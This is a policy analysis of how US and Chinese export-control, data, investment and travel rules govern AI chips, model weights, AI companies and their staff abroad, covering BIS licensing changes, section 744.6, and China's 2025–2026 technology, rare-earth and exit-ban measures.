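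In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from both companies' Chinese plants on December 31, although the companies had good reason to think the matter was settled. BIS did not accuse either company of breaking the rules. It said it was closing a "loophole" that put US competitors at a disadvantage. BIS intended to grant licenses for what the plants needed to keep running, but not for expansions or upgrades, and estimated that the change would add about a thousand license applications a year.

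At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that the US government had approved annual licenses for both companies' equipment shipments in 2026. The factories kept running, and the companies did not have to apply for each shipment. But they now had permission for one year instead of an open-ended approval. A chip factory takes years to pay for itself, so a manager who wants to replace a production line has to guess what BIS will allow several years from now.

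BIS also appears to be reducing the program for Chinese companies. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that since November 23, 2026, suppliers have needed extra licenses to send certain goods to three chipmakers in China.

The case is a warning to host governments elsewhere. Samsung and SK Hynix come from a US ally and had done what BIS asked, yet BIS changed its position on them in less than two years. It could do the same to a data center in Riyadh. The comparison has limits because the Korean companies' plants are in China, where BIS has the strongest reasons to restrict new technology. The Gulf states were also evidently not deterred, since G42 and Humain accepted their licenses three months after BIS's announcement.

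A data center also loses less at first than a chip factory does if the United States cuts off exports. Samsung's factory needs a constant supply of spare parts and service for its US machines. Chips already in a Saudi data center will keep working if BIS refuses the next shipment, though repairs and software updates may become harder. The damage comes later, when competitors install a new generation of chips and the Saudi company cannot. A cautious host might order as many chips as possible before any refusal, or keep some Chinese suppliers in reserve. The second response would worry the officials who wrote the conditions.

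### The control on model weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training so that the model produces useful answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers without repeating the training. Weights are also easier to move than chips, which have to be physically transported. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS pointed out that a thief can send stolen weights anywhere in the world instantly.

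The rule therefore created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 757 H200s that a data center can rent to Chinese customers without triggering section 744.24 would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about five times the threshold to train, while the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was below it.

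The control applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Once a developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama, anyone can download them and a license requirement would achieve little. For the same reason, BIS left out closed models that were weaker than the best open ones. A Chinese company could have narrowed the US control by publishing the weights of a model stronger than the best existing open one.

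Developers needed a license to send model weights abroad, even to themselves. For example, copying a model to its own servers in Singapore to serve Asian customers faster would have counted as an export for a US company, which would have needed BIS's permission and strong security at the site. BIS also added a foreign direct product rule for weights, under which a model that a foreign company trained on controlled chips could fall under US law even if no American had worked on it.

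Customers would have noticed little, because BIS expressly imposed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive its answers. Neither kind of use transfers the model's weights to the customer.

The November 2026 rule removed entry 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the related warning sign for exporters. Weights that a US developer keeps private are still subject to the EAR as unpublished software or technology. The developer therefore cannot send them to a company on the Entity List without a license, but it can store them in most other countries without asking BIS.

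### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department used export controls against two AI models only a few months before the repeal of 4E091, so the repeal may not mean that BIS has stopped controlling models. On June 12, 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the department forced Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1.

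This is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier position that a customer who uses a program online does not receive an export. Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations in June, but BIS had promised not to enforce it. The entry also restricted sending a model's weights abroad, not using the model to answer a foreign customer's questions.

The department more likely used an individual notice, often called an "is informed" letter. Several sections of the EAR let BIS tell a company that a particular transaction needs a license because of the risk of a dangerous end use or end user. Nvidia received such notices in August 2022 for its A100 and H100 chips, and the government again informed it directly when it restricted the H20 in April 2025. A letter can take effect immediately, without public comment, and BIS need not publish it. But it must concern an activity the EAR can regulate, such as an export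 or certain support by a US person, so Commerce would have had to treat at least part of Anthropic's service as such an activity.

Export controls do not normally stop an American in the United States from buying an American product, but a requirement aimed at foreigners could still have led to the full withdrawal in June. The deemed export rule also covers foreigners inside the United States, and an AI company rarely knows its customers' citizenship, so it may be able to comply only by switching a model off for everyone. This explanation is an inference from how the rules work, and Commerce may have ordered a complete withdrawal for other reasons.

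An executive order that same month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the system de facto licensing. Developers may be reluctant to refuse access after seeing a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks.

The withdrawal shows how much power a home state has over customers abroad when its own company runs the service. Chips already installed in a Riyadh data center keep working if BIS blocks further shipments, but a hospital in Singapore loses a model the day its US developer switches it off, even if nobody suspects the hospital of anything. Foreign customers had little warning in June and may not get more next time. Deleting 4E091 also removed the only published threshold developers could use to tell which of their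 models the government considered dangerous enough to control.

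## Can a state control the work its nationals do abroad?

Section 744.6 of the EAR can make it illegal for an American to do certain work abroad, even if no US chip, software or technology is involved. Suppose a US citizen who works for an advanced Chinese chip plant repairs a Japanese machine that is outside the EAR. The American needs a license from BIS for that repair, but a Japanese colleague could do the same work without one.

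The United States began to control such work in the 1990s, when it was worried about Americans helping foreign weapons programs (Akin Gump, *BIS Has New Authorities to Impose Controls over Activities of US Persons*). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 kept the older controls and extended them to cover support for foreign military intelligence services. It directs the President to control specific activities of US persons "wherever located" (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). BIS wrote the new authority into section 744.6 in January 2021 (*Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*).

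### Who is bound, and what counts as support

The definition of a US person depends partly on legal status and partly on location. An American who left the country as a baby and has never worked there is a US person, and refugees and people granted asylum also count. A Chinese doctoral student in California is a US person too, but stops being one after returning to Beijing.

Without a license, a US person may not "support" nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, with some exceptions for particular countries. The same goes for the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Burma, Cambodia and a few heavily embargoed countries. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the government's online text of the section, defines support as any of the following:

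- shipping an item from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within one, even though the item is not subject to the EAR;
- facilitating such a shipment or transfer;
- performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the prohibited use.

The last of these is very broad. An American banker in Dubai who knowingly arranges a loan so that a Chinese military intelligence agency can buy German cameras counts as supporting the agency, even though neither the money nor the cameras are American. Before 2021 the rule covered only work that would "directly assist" a weapons program.

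The list of users is much narrower. Akin Gump explains that a military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard. This definition excludes ordinary infantry units and civilian spy agencies.

### Branches, subsidiaries and their American staff

Section 744.6 binds a US company's foreign branches, which are legally the same company, but not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. It does bind any Americans who work at those subsidiaries.

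Suppose Chinese military intelligence asks the Kuala Lumpur office of a US software company to clean up data for an AI model. The work would use no items subject to the EAR. If the office is a branch, the company needs a license. If it is a Malaysian subsidiary, it can accept the work and have its Malaysian engineers do it. An American engineer in the same office cannot do the work, and an executive in California who approved the contract would probably be facilitating or assisting the work.

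Congress could have covered subsidiaries. The same statute's ban on US companies joining foreign boycotts also applies to any foreign subsidiary that a US company controls in fact. The Treasury's rules on investment in Chinese AI companies, in effect since January 2025, also require a US parent to try to stop its controlled subsidiaries from making prohibited investments.

The gap matters more for advice, programming and data work, in which no controlled item changes hands, than for work that involves advanced AI chips. Those chips are nearly always subject to the EAR, so the rules on items also apply to the subsidiary.

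Rapa, a trade lawyer, points out in *The Silicon Curtain* (2024) that an employer can also be liable if its American staff break rules that do not otherwise apply to the company. He suggests that foreign companies keep Americans out of the restricted work. A large company with many engineers can do this, but in a small one it gives the manager a reason not to hire an American.

### The withdrawals of October 2022

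BIS had normally sent its "is informed" notices as confidential letters to particular companies. On October 7, 2022, it instead published a regulation informing all Americans that they needed a license for certain work on advanced chips in China, a step that Akin Gump calls unprecedented. BIS reasoned that the chips could end up in weapons or with military intelligence, and that the people doing the work might never find out. An American engineer at a covered plant therefore needed a license even if they knew of no military use.

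The restrictions on people took effect five days later. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing employees from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips. Pan, Cao and Qu's *Tech war* reported that ASML, the Dutch lithography company, also restricted its American staff from serving Chinese customers.

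The documented numbers are fairly small. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said companies such as KLA and Lam withdrew "dozens" of technical support staff from YMTC. The *Journal* separately counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Evertiq cited a market research firm's description of "mass withdrawals" of American workers from Chinese companies, but gave no total. S&P Global reported that Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in sales in one quarter, though that estimate covered the October rules as a whole.

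A few people can matter a great deal in a chip plant. Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*, relaying other reporting, quotes an anonymous senior YMTC engineer who said that some of the departing Americans had been key to the company's breakthroughs. YMTC survived the departures, and about a year later the analysis firm TechInsights found one of YMTC's most advanced memory chips in a consumer product. The Americans may still have been important, since YMTC had already developed much of the technology and bought the machines.

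Some of the Americans may have left unnecessarily. BIS did not publish its first explanations until October 28. It then said that the rule did not cover clerical work or carrying out someone else's decision, provided the work was not directly related to supplying or servicing items for an advanced plant. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls on Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Items* (2022) still concluded that the rule barred almost any direct help with servicing. *Just the Facts*, on JD Supra, argued that companies had needed this guidance on the first day and questioned whether the law had required every departure.

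But people understandably didn't wait, because a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and no employer could promise an engineer that BIS would read the rule narrowly.

### The exclusion for staff of US and allied companies

The 2022 rule treated an American working at ASML much like an American working at YMTC. ASML could send a Dutch engineer instead, so the rule inconvenienced the company and its American staff without necessarily stopping service to a Chinese plant.

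In October 2023, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* exempted individual Americans from the chipmaking restrictions if they work for a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, two lists of partners that include Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The exemption does not apply if the company is majority-owned by one headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

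The table shows whether an American engineer now needs a license under section 744.6 to repair a machine at an advanced Chinese chip plant if the machine is not subject to the EAR.

| Engineer's employer | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Dutch toolmaker | No |
| A Singapore service company with local owners | No |
| A Singapore service company that a Chinese group majority-owns | Yes |
| A Malaysian service company | Yes |
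| The Chinese chip plant itself | Yes |

A freelancer has to apply the test to each client separately. The exclusion covers only individuals, so a US toolmaker is still bound as a company even when its employees are not. The exclusion does not extend to weapons or military intelligence, whoever the employer is.

The 2023 change is a sensible way to limit Chinese companies' access to American expertise without making Americans a liability for allied firms. It also leaves more control to allied governments. If the Dutch government permits ASML to service a machine that is outside the EAR, BIS can no longer use section 744.6 to keep ASML's American engineers from doing the work.

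### Working for a foreign AI lab

Section 744.6 does not generally stop an American from training AI models for a foreign lab, even a Chinese one. Its chipmaking restrictions cover people who authorize or deliver shipments of certain items to Chinese chip plants, or service those items there. An American who improves a language model at an AI company in Hangzhou does none of these things. That person does need a license, however, if they know that the work may assist a weapons program or military intelligence.

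The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), issued on May 13, explains how this applies to AI. It says that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in D:5 countries and Macau. It lists three activities that may need a license. The first two are supplying chips to data centers and changing the use of chips already there. The third is a US person's support, contract, service or employment that may assist the training of models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

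Read alone, the third item could cover any American who helps any Chinese lab. But the sentence introducing the list requires knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* also ties the license requirement to those uses. The narrower reading is better because the statement interprets existing regulations and does not amend them.

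The harder problem is deciding what somebody knows. Suppose an American trains a general-purpose model for a Chinese lab that sells to banks, hospitals and one military intelligence agency. If the agency ordered the model, the American clearly needs a license. If the agency only subscribes to the same service as the other customers, it is less clear whether the American needs one, because any improvement to the model "may benefit" the agency. A cautious American would leave the lab, but this rule would give a Chinese colleague with the same information no reason to leave.

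BIS also warned that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if nobody has broken the EAR. A lab could therefore be listed for work that its American employees were legally free to do.

The US government has considered broader controls. In December 2022 Congress amended the 2018 Act to give BIS authority over Americans' support for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". The amendment's sponsors wanted to stop Americans from helping foreign police and spies monitor dissidents. They cited a Reuters investigation that found the United Arab Emirates had hired more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives. In July 2024 BIS proposed rules to use the new authority in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) and a companion proposal.

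Section 744.6 still did not include those proposals on August 13, 2026. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule on remote access includes no changes to that section. The May 2025 statement appears to remain current, since in mid-2026 Baker McKenzie was still advising data center operators to consult it.

BIS could probably tighten the rule for AI quickly by informing all Americans that training large models for companies headquartered in China requires a license, much as it did for chipmaking in 2022. This would affect many more people whose work has no military purpose, and BIS would have to explain why training a shopping assistant could support military intelligence.

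### Showing technology to a foreigner

The deemed export rule deals with the opposite situation, in which a foreign national gets access to the technology inside the United States. If an engineer in California explains controlled chip technology to a Chinese colleague there, the explanation counts as an export to China. So does letting the colleague read the documents, or inspect equipment in a way that reveals the technology. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a US permanent resident.

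The rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Under the State Department's arms export rules, explaining controlled technology to that engineer would count as an export to both China and Canada, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

The rule has a large gap for AI chips. When BIS began controlling those chips in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the main new license requirement. A US chip designer could need a license to email a file to Shenzhen but not to show the same file to a Chinese employee in California. BIS may have made the exemption because US chip companies employ many Chinese engineers. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) explain that separate anti-terrorism controls still required licenses for people from Iran, North Korea and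 Syria.

Training methods for AI models are even less restricted. They have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List, so an AI lab in San Francisco can usually explain them to a Chinese researcher on its staff without a license.

### Citizenship, speech and knowledge

International law generally accepts that a state may regulate its nationals abroad, but people can renounce their nationality. Gerald Yin founded AMEC, one of China's main makers of chip equipment, after a long career in Silicon Valley. AMEC's earlier reports listed him as a US citizen, but its April 2025 annual report listed him as Chinese. Someone who renounces US citizenship can take a job that section 744.6 would have barred, though they remain liable for earlier violations.

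People who renounce US citizenship lose the right to live in the United States, and wealthy people may owe an exit tax. Former citizens also become US persons again whenever they visit, so one who approves a restricted shipment by phone during a visit could still break the rule. Renouncing is easiest for people whose careers and families are already in China, and they may also be the people BIS would most like to stop.

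The rule also restricts speech, because much skilled work consists of explaining things. BIS excludes published information and fundamental research from the chipmaking restrictions, but the section has no matching exclusion from the restrictions on weapons and military intelligence. An American who publishes a training method for everyone is in a strong legal position, but would not be if paid to apply that method for a Chinese military intelligence agency.

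US courts have allowed similar limits. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. The Court distinguished such support from independent advocacy. A ban on training any model for any Chinese company would be harder to defend, since most of those companies have no comparable connection to violence.

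Section 744.6 restricts Americans' work more than their movement. An American may live in Wuhan and visit a chip plant there, but may not repair certain machines in the plant. China, by contrast, restricts some AI staff from traveling abroad.

Neither the US-person rule nor the deemed export rule can remove what somebody has already learned. BIS accepts this in its deemed export policy, under which a foreigner who lawfully received technology before a new control needs no license to retain it, but does need one to receive different controlled technology. An engineer who returns home to China can still break the law by sharing controlled technology there, but BIS would struggle to separate a protected design from ten years of general experience. The Americans who left YMTC in 2022 could stop repairing its machines, but their Chinese colleagues kept what the Americans had taught them.

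### The American engineer in Malaysia

The US citizen who maintains the chips in the hypothetical Malaysian data center can normally keep the job. The chipmaking restrictions do not apply because the data center only uses chips. The tenant's Chinese nationality does not by itself make the work illegal, even though maintaining the machines helps the tenant train its model.

If the engineer learns that the model is for an intelligence unit of the Chinese armed forces, the engineer would then need a license to continue. BIS would probably refuse, since it reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. The Singapore owner could move the engineer to machines that serve other customers, but if all the customers share the same machines, the engineer may have to resign.

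The engineer could lose the job under a different rule even if the model has no military use. Akin Gump notes that nobody, American or foreign, may service an item subject to the EAR knowing that it has been involved in a violation. If the owner starts renting 2,000 H200s to the Chinese lab without the license that section 744.24 now requires, an engineer who knows this cannot lawfully keep the machines running. In BIS's view, the same is true of a Malaysian colleague, so the owner could not solve the problem by replacing the American. But the American risks more by ignoring the rule, because going home means entering the United States.

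## How does China control AI technology, firms and staff that move abroad?

When a Chinese AI company moves to Singapore, it takes code, user data, shareholders and engineers with it, and China regulates each of these under a different law. The commerce ministry decides on technology exports, and the Cyberspace Administration of China decides on data exports. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, leads reviews of foreign investment. One of these offices can stop a company that has satisfied another.

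The government has published all of these laws. Press reports also describe unpublished controls, mainly on travel by AI staff and foreign investment in AI companies. Most of those reports rely on unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence of what a company has to do.

### The Export Control Law of 2020

China's Export Control Law, which took effect on December 1, 2020, covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, including related technology and services. Anyone who sends a listed item out of China needs a license. A Chinese citizen or organization also needs one to provide a listed item to a foreigner, even inside China, which is similar to the US rule on deemed exports. An unlisted item can also need a license if the exporter knows, or should know, that it could endanger China's national security or help a weapons program.

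The commerce ministry decides whether to license exports of dual-use items. The fine for exporting without a license is five to ten times the value of the unlicensed business if that value is at least 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A company that exports 10 million yuan of controlled equipment without a license could therefore owe 50 to 100 million yuan.

Article 44 of China's export control law makes organizations and individuals outside China legally liable if they break the export control rules and endanger China's security and interests, or hinder its nonproliferation duties. The article does not specify which foreign sales need a license or how large the penalties would be, so for several years foreign companies could do little to comply.

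Regulations on dual-use items filled part of this gap in December 2024. They let the commerce ministry control three kinds of transfer between foreign countries:

- specified items that originally came from China;
- foreign-made products that contain specified Chinese items;
- foreign-made products that somebody made with specified Chinese technology.

These rules closely match the US rules on reexports, de minimis content and foreign direct products. But a foreign company has no duty until the ministry names the items.

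### The rare earth rules of October 2025

The ministry first used this power widely on October 9, 2025, for rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use some of them to make strong magnets, and chipmakers use small amounts. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

Under the content test, a foreign company needed a Chinese license to export certain magnets, parts and materials if listed Chinese rare earth items made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. For example, the maker of a $2,000 Japanese motor assembly would have needed Beijing's permission to ship it to Germany if it contained $2 worth of listed Chinese magnet material. Under the usual US threshold of 25 percent, the controlled content would have to be worth more than $500. But the United States has no minimum for some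 items, so the Chinese threshold was not the strictest ever set.

The direct product test applied to listed items that a foreign plant produced with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet making or recycling, even if none of the metal was Chinese. A companion notice barred Chinese citizens from giving substantial help to such work abroad without a license. This rule resembled US restrictions on Americans who service Chinese chip plants, but it covered rare earth work anywhere outside China.

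Under its licensing policy, the ministry planned to refuse sales to foreign militaries and to decide case by case if the end use was making advanced chips, making the equipment to produce them, or developing AI with potential military uses. This would have let China ask a Korean chipmaker's suppliers what the finished chips were for, as BIS does.

No foreign company ever had to apply the content or direct product tests, which were due to start on December 1, 2025. China suspended them in November 2025 under its truce with the United States. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was to end, the commerce ministry extended it to January 10, 2027, in a statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six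 suspended notices, including the two with the extraterritorial rules.

The rules are therefore not in force in early December 2026, but they will return in January unless China acts again. An older licensing requirement for seven other rare earths has been in force since April 2025 and was never suspended. It applies to shipments leaving China, which customs officers can stop, so it is much easier to enforce than a rule covering a motor shipped from Japan to Germany.

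### The technology catalogue and its AI entries

For AI software and know-how, the more important instrument is the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. China first published it in 2001 and, according to the Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025), revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. Nobody may export technologies in the prohibited part, and companies need a license to export those in the restricted part, which is much longer. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the catalogue itself does not explain how officials decide on license applications, though other regulations do.

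Those regulations define an export as any transfer of technology from China to another country through trade, investment or cooperation. Selling a patent and providing a technical service both count. A Beijing company that gives its Singapore subsidiary restricted source code is exporting it, even though the code stays within the group.

A company applies for an export license in two stages. It first applies to the provincial commerce department, which consults science officials and has 30 working days to decide. Approval comes with a letter of intent, which the company needs before it can hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party. After signing the contract, it applies for the license. Exporting without a license, if the case is not criminal, carries a fine of one to five times the illegal gains.

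The ministries added the catalogue's main AI entries in August 2020, when the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. These entries cover speech recognition and other technology for talking to machines, automatic essay grading, and personalized recommendations based on data analysis. The recommendations entry applies to TikTok's recommender system, so ByteDance could no longer include it in a sale without Beijing's consent.

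Old entries can also cover new products. In *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), the law firm Withers says officials probably treated the reasoning engine of the AI agent Manus as recommendation technology. An agent that writes code and books flights has little in common with a video feed, so a developer could easily have concluded that the entry did not apply.

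### The draft AI controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 new export-control entries, 23 of them for AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, lists 14 additions to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. It would also cover AI agents for national defense, critical infrastructure and core government work.

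The restricted part would matter more to commercial developers. According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), it could include models with at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) and models with certain world-leading capabilities. Two current models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Beijing-based Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, exceed the parameter threshold.

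A parameter count is easy to check, but it is a weaker measure of a model's capability than the amount of computing used to train it, because a lab can get a better result by training a smaller model for longer. The US control on model weights, which BIS has now repealed, was based on training compute. If the parameter threshold were the only test, developers would have a reason to stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the US limits. The capability test makes the control harder to avoid in this way, but a company may not know whether its model leads the world until others have tested it.

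According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover companies that deploy models containing restricted technology overseas, but not those that only give foreigners access through an API. For example, Alibaba would need a license to install such a model in a Jakarta data center, but not to answer Jakarta customers' questions from servers in Hangzhou. Some customers may insist on local installation to keep their data out of China. BIS made the same distinction in 2025.

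Leading Chinese developers also publish the weights of many models for anyone to download. The final catalogue's treatment of publication will therefore matter to users around the world, most of whom have never dealt directly with a Chinese company.

The ministries do not appear to have adopted the proposed entries as of early December 2026, although some headlines described them as already in force. But EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry regularly revises the catalogue, but this draft is much more specific about AI than the 2020 entries,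 so a company with a model of 2.5 trillion parameters would know that it needs to apply.

### Data that leaves China

AI companies also need permission to send some kinds of data abroad. Under rules that China relaxed in March 2024, most companies must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration if they do any of the following:

- export "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked;
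- export the personal information of more than a million people in a calendar year;
- export sensitive personal information, such as medical or financial records, about more than 10,000 people in a year.

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment for smaller amounts too. Below these thresholds, a company can often use a standard contract instead. Withers overstates the rule for smaller data sets when it writes that training data from China needs a rigorous assessment if it contains any personal information.

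Under Chinese rules, letting someone abroad view data on a server in China counts as exporting the data. Suppose a Beijing company with three million Chinese users opens an office in Singapore, and the engineers there log in to read chat records. The company needs an assessment even if nobody downloads a file. BIS, by contrast, generally does not treat remote logins to rented chips as exports.

Officials can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of its previous year's revenue for serious violations of the personal information law. They can also order it to suspend its business, which is the greater danger for a start-up with many users and little revenue.

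The data rules do less to stop a company from moving a trained model abroad. The model's weights may reflect what millions of Chinese users wrote, but they are not a copy of those records, and a company can usually move the weights without the training data. China therefore needs the technology catalogue to control the model itself.

### Foreign investors in Chinese AI companies

China's foreign investment security review has had its present form since December 2020. Withers explains that investors must file before closing a deal that would give them control of a company in certain sectors, including important information technology and internet services, and "key technologies". Control can come from a majority stake or from significant influence over the company's decisions. Investors in military-related businesses must file even if they would not gain control.

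An office under the NDRC, which works with the commerce ministry, has 15 working days to decide whether to review an investment. An ordinary review takes up to 30 working days and a special review up to 60, though the office can extend a special review. It can approve the investment, impose conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed the deal, the office can order them to restore the situation that existed before it.

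The rules set no specific penalty for failing to file. According to Withers, most investors and their advisers saw little benefit in filing early, because the worst likely outcome was an order to reverse the deal. They also had little reason to expect such an order. In *No more middle ground*, Tao (2026) found only a few known uses of such reviews since the mid-2000s, including the American investment firm Carlyle's bid for the machinery maker XCMG in 2005.

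In April 2026, the NDRC's order against Meta's purchase of Manus became the first publicly announced prohibition under the 2020 rules. A buyer can still decide not to file, but it now has to consider the risk of being ordered to reverse the deal, which is much harder after it has paid the shareholders and absorbed the staff.

### Chinese investment abroad

In June 2026, China published a regulation on outbound investment by Chinese companies and residents. It took effect on July 1. Xinhua's English translation, *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, mistranslates "outbound" as "foreign" in its title. Two of the regulation's articles matter especially for AI.

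Article 13 bars investors from using a foreign project to move technology, services or data whose export China prohibits or restricts. It explicitly covers transfers through postings abroad, remote guidance and training. For example, a Beijing company might send five engineers to its new Singapore subsidiary, where they rebuild its recommendation system from memory. If the company had no license for that technology, it has broken the rule even though no file crossed the border.

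Article 15 creates a security review for foreign investments that affect or may affect national security, and for transfers of the related assets. The NDRC and the commerce ministry lead the review. The Jerusalem Post points out that the regulation does not specify which deals they will block. Supporting rules have to specify when a company must file.

China's fines for prohibited investments abroad are small. A company that makes one must stop, sell its stake and give up its gains. It faces a fine only if it disobeys, and the maximum is 1 percent of the investment, or $1 million on a $100 million project. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, put the limit at 10 percent, but the regulation sets it at 10 thousandths, which is 1 percent. Responsible managers can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The main deterrents are the forced sale and a possible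 ban on investing abroad for one to three years.

Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* explains why the government wanted a regulation at this level. Ministries have limited power to create penalties, so under their older rules they could mostly order corrections or withhold favorable treatment. The regulation took more than a year to draft, and neither it nor the official explanation mentions Manus.

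The regulation binds investors within China. Its text does not support the broader reading in The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*, which describes it as a claim over any deal involving technology from China. A Singapore company whose owners have all left China is not obviously covered, even if it began in Beijing. A founder who still lives in Beijing and holds shares in a Singapore company is covered, because the regulation includes resident individuals as investors. The government has not yet written the detailed rules for these individuals.

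### Exit bans and travel approval

Since September 15, 2026, the Chinese government has had a more explicit power to stop founders and engineers from leaving to work abroad. Under the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), as translated by Sinocism, the commerce ministry and other central departments can bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if their violations of export control or technology trade rules may endanger industrial or technological security.

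The same article sets no time limit on exit bans for technology violations, although it limits bans for other offenses to between six months and three years. The authorities must normally tell the person in writing why they were banned and how to challenge the ban, but they can withhold this information if disclosing it might affect national security. That exception could apply to many technology cases.

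Song and Guan (2026), also at Han Kun, stress that the power requires an actual violation. Officials cannot use it against an engineer simply for working in AI or for a particular employer, and the regulation does not create a general exit-approval system. The immigration agency and the internet regulator have also said that ordinary travelers need not worry. But the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that officials can define such offenses vaguely and adjust them easily (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). He expects outsiders to learn what the power means only when the government uses it. A Japanese company's blog, Timewell (2026), reported no implementing rules and no known use of the power by November 6.

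Press reports describe a much stricter practice. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visits to the United States. The next month, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff. This is a company restriction rather than a government exit ban, but the effect on employees who want to travel may be similar.

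In 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, Chinese authorities began requiring top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the requirement now also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Officials plan to extend the requirement to more people over time, according to a summary of the report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). China had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies (iNews24, 2026), and it now treats private AI staff similarly.

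The reported practice does not follow from the published regulation, which punishes violations. Under the reported system, people who have not been accused of anything must get permission to travel, and so must their children. Several reports over more than eighteen months are broadly consistent, so some form of travel approval for senior staff very probably exists. Nobody outside the government knows how many people it covers or whether refusals are common.

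Such a system clearly puts pressure on an executive with a family in Beijing, but not on a researcher who has already settled in California. It also gives ambitious students a reason to leave early. In its report, Bloomberg raised the possibility that young specialists will choose between staying in China and leaving near the start of their careers.

### Unpublished advice on foreign investment

China's published rules do not require every AI company to get approval before taking foreign money. But after the Manus decision, the media reported that the government had told several leading companies to do so. According to Tao, officials informally advised Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept US or other foreign investment without clearance. Withers describes reports of an approval requirement for American capital only. Investment from a fund in Abu Dhabi or Singapore would therefore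 need clearance according to Tao, but not according to the reports Withers describes.

A company that gets informal advice has no deadline for an answer and no decision to appeal. Informal advice also works quickly. ByteDance may need a license from the commerce ministry for its next foreign project, so it cannot easily ignore the ministry, and officials have little need to threaten a fine.

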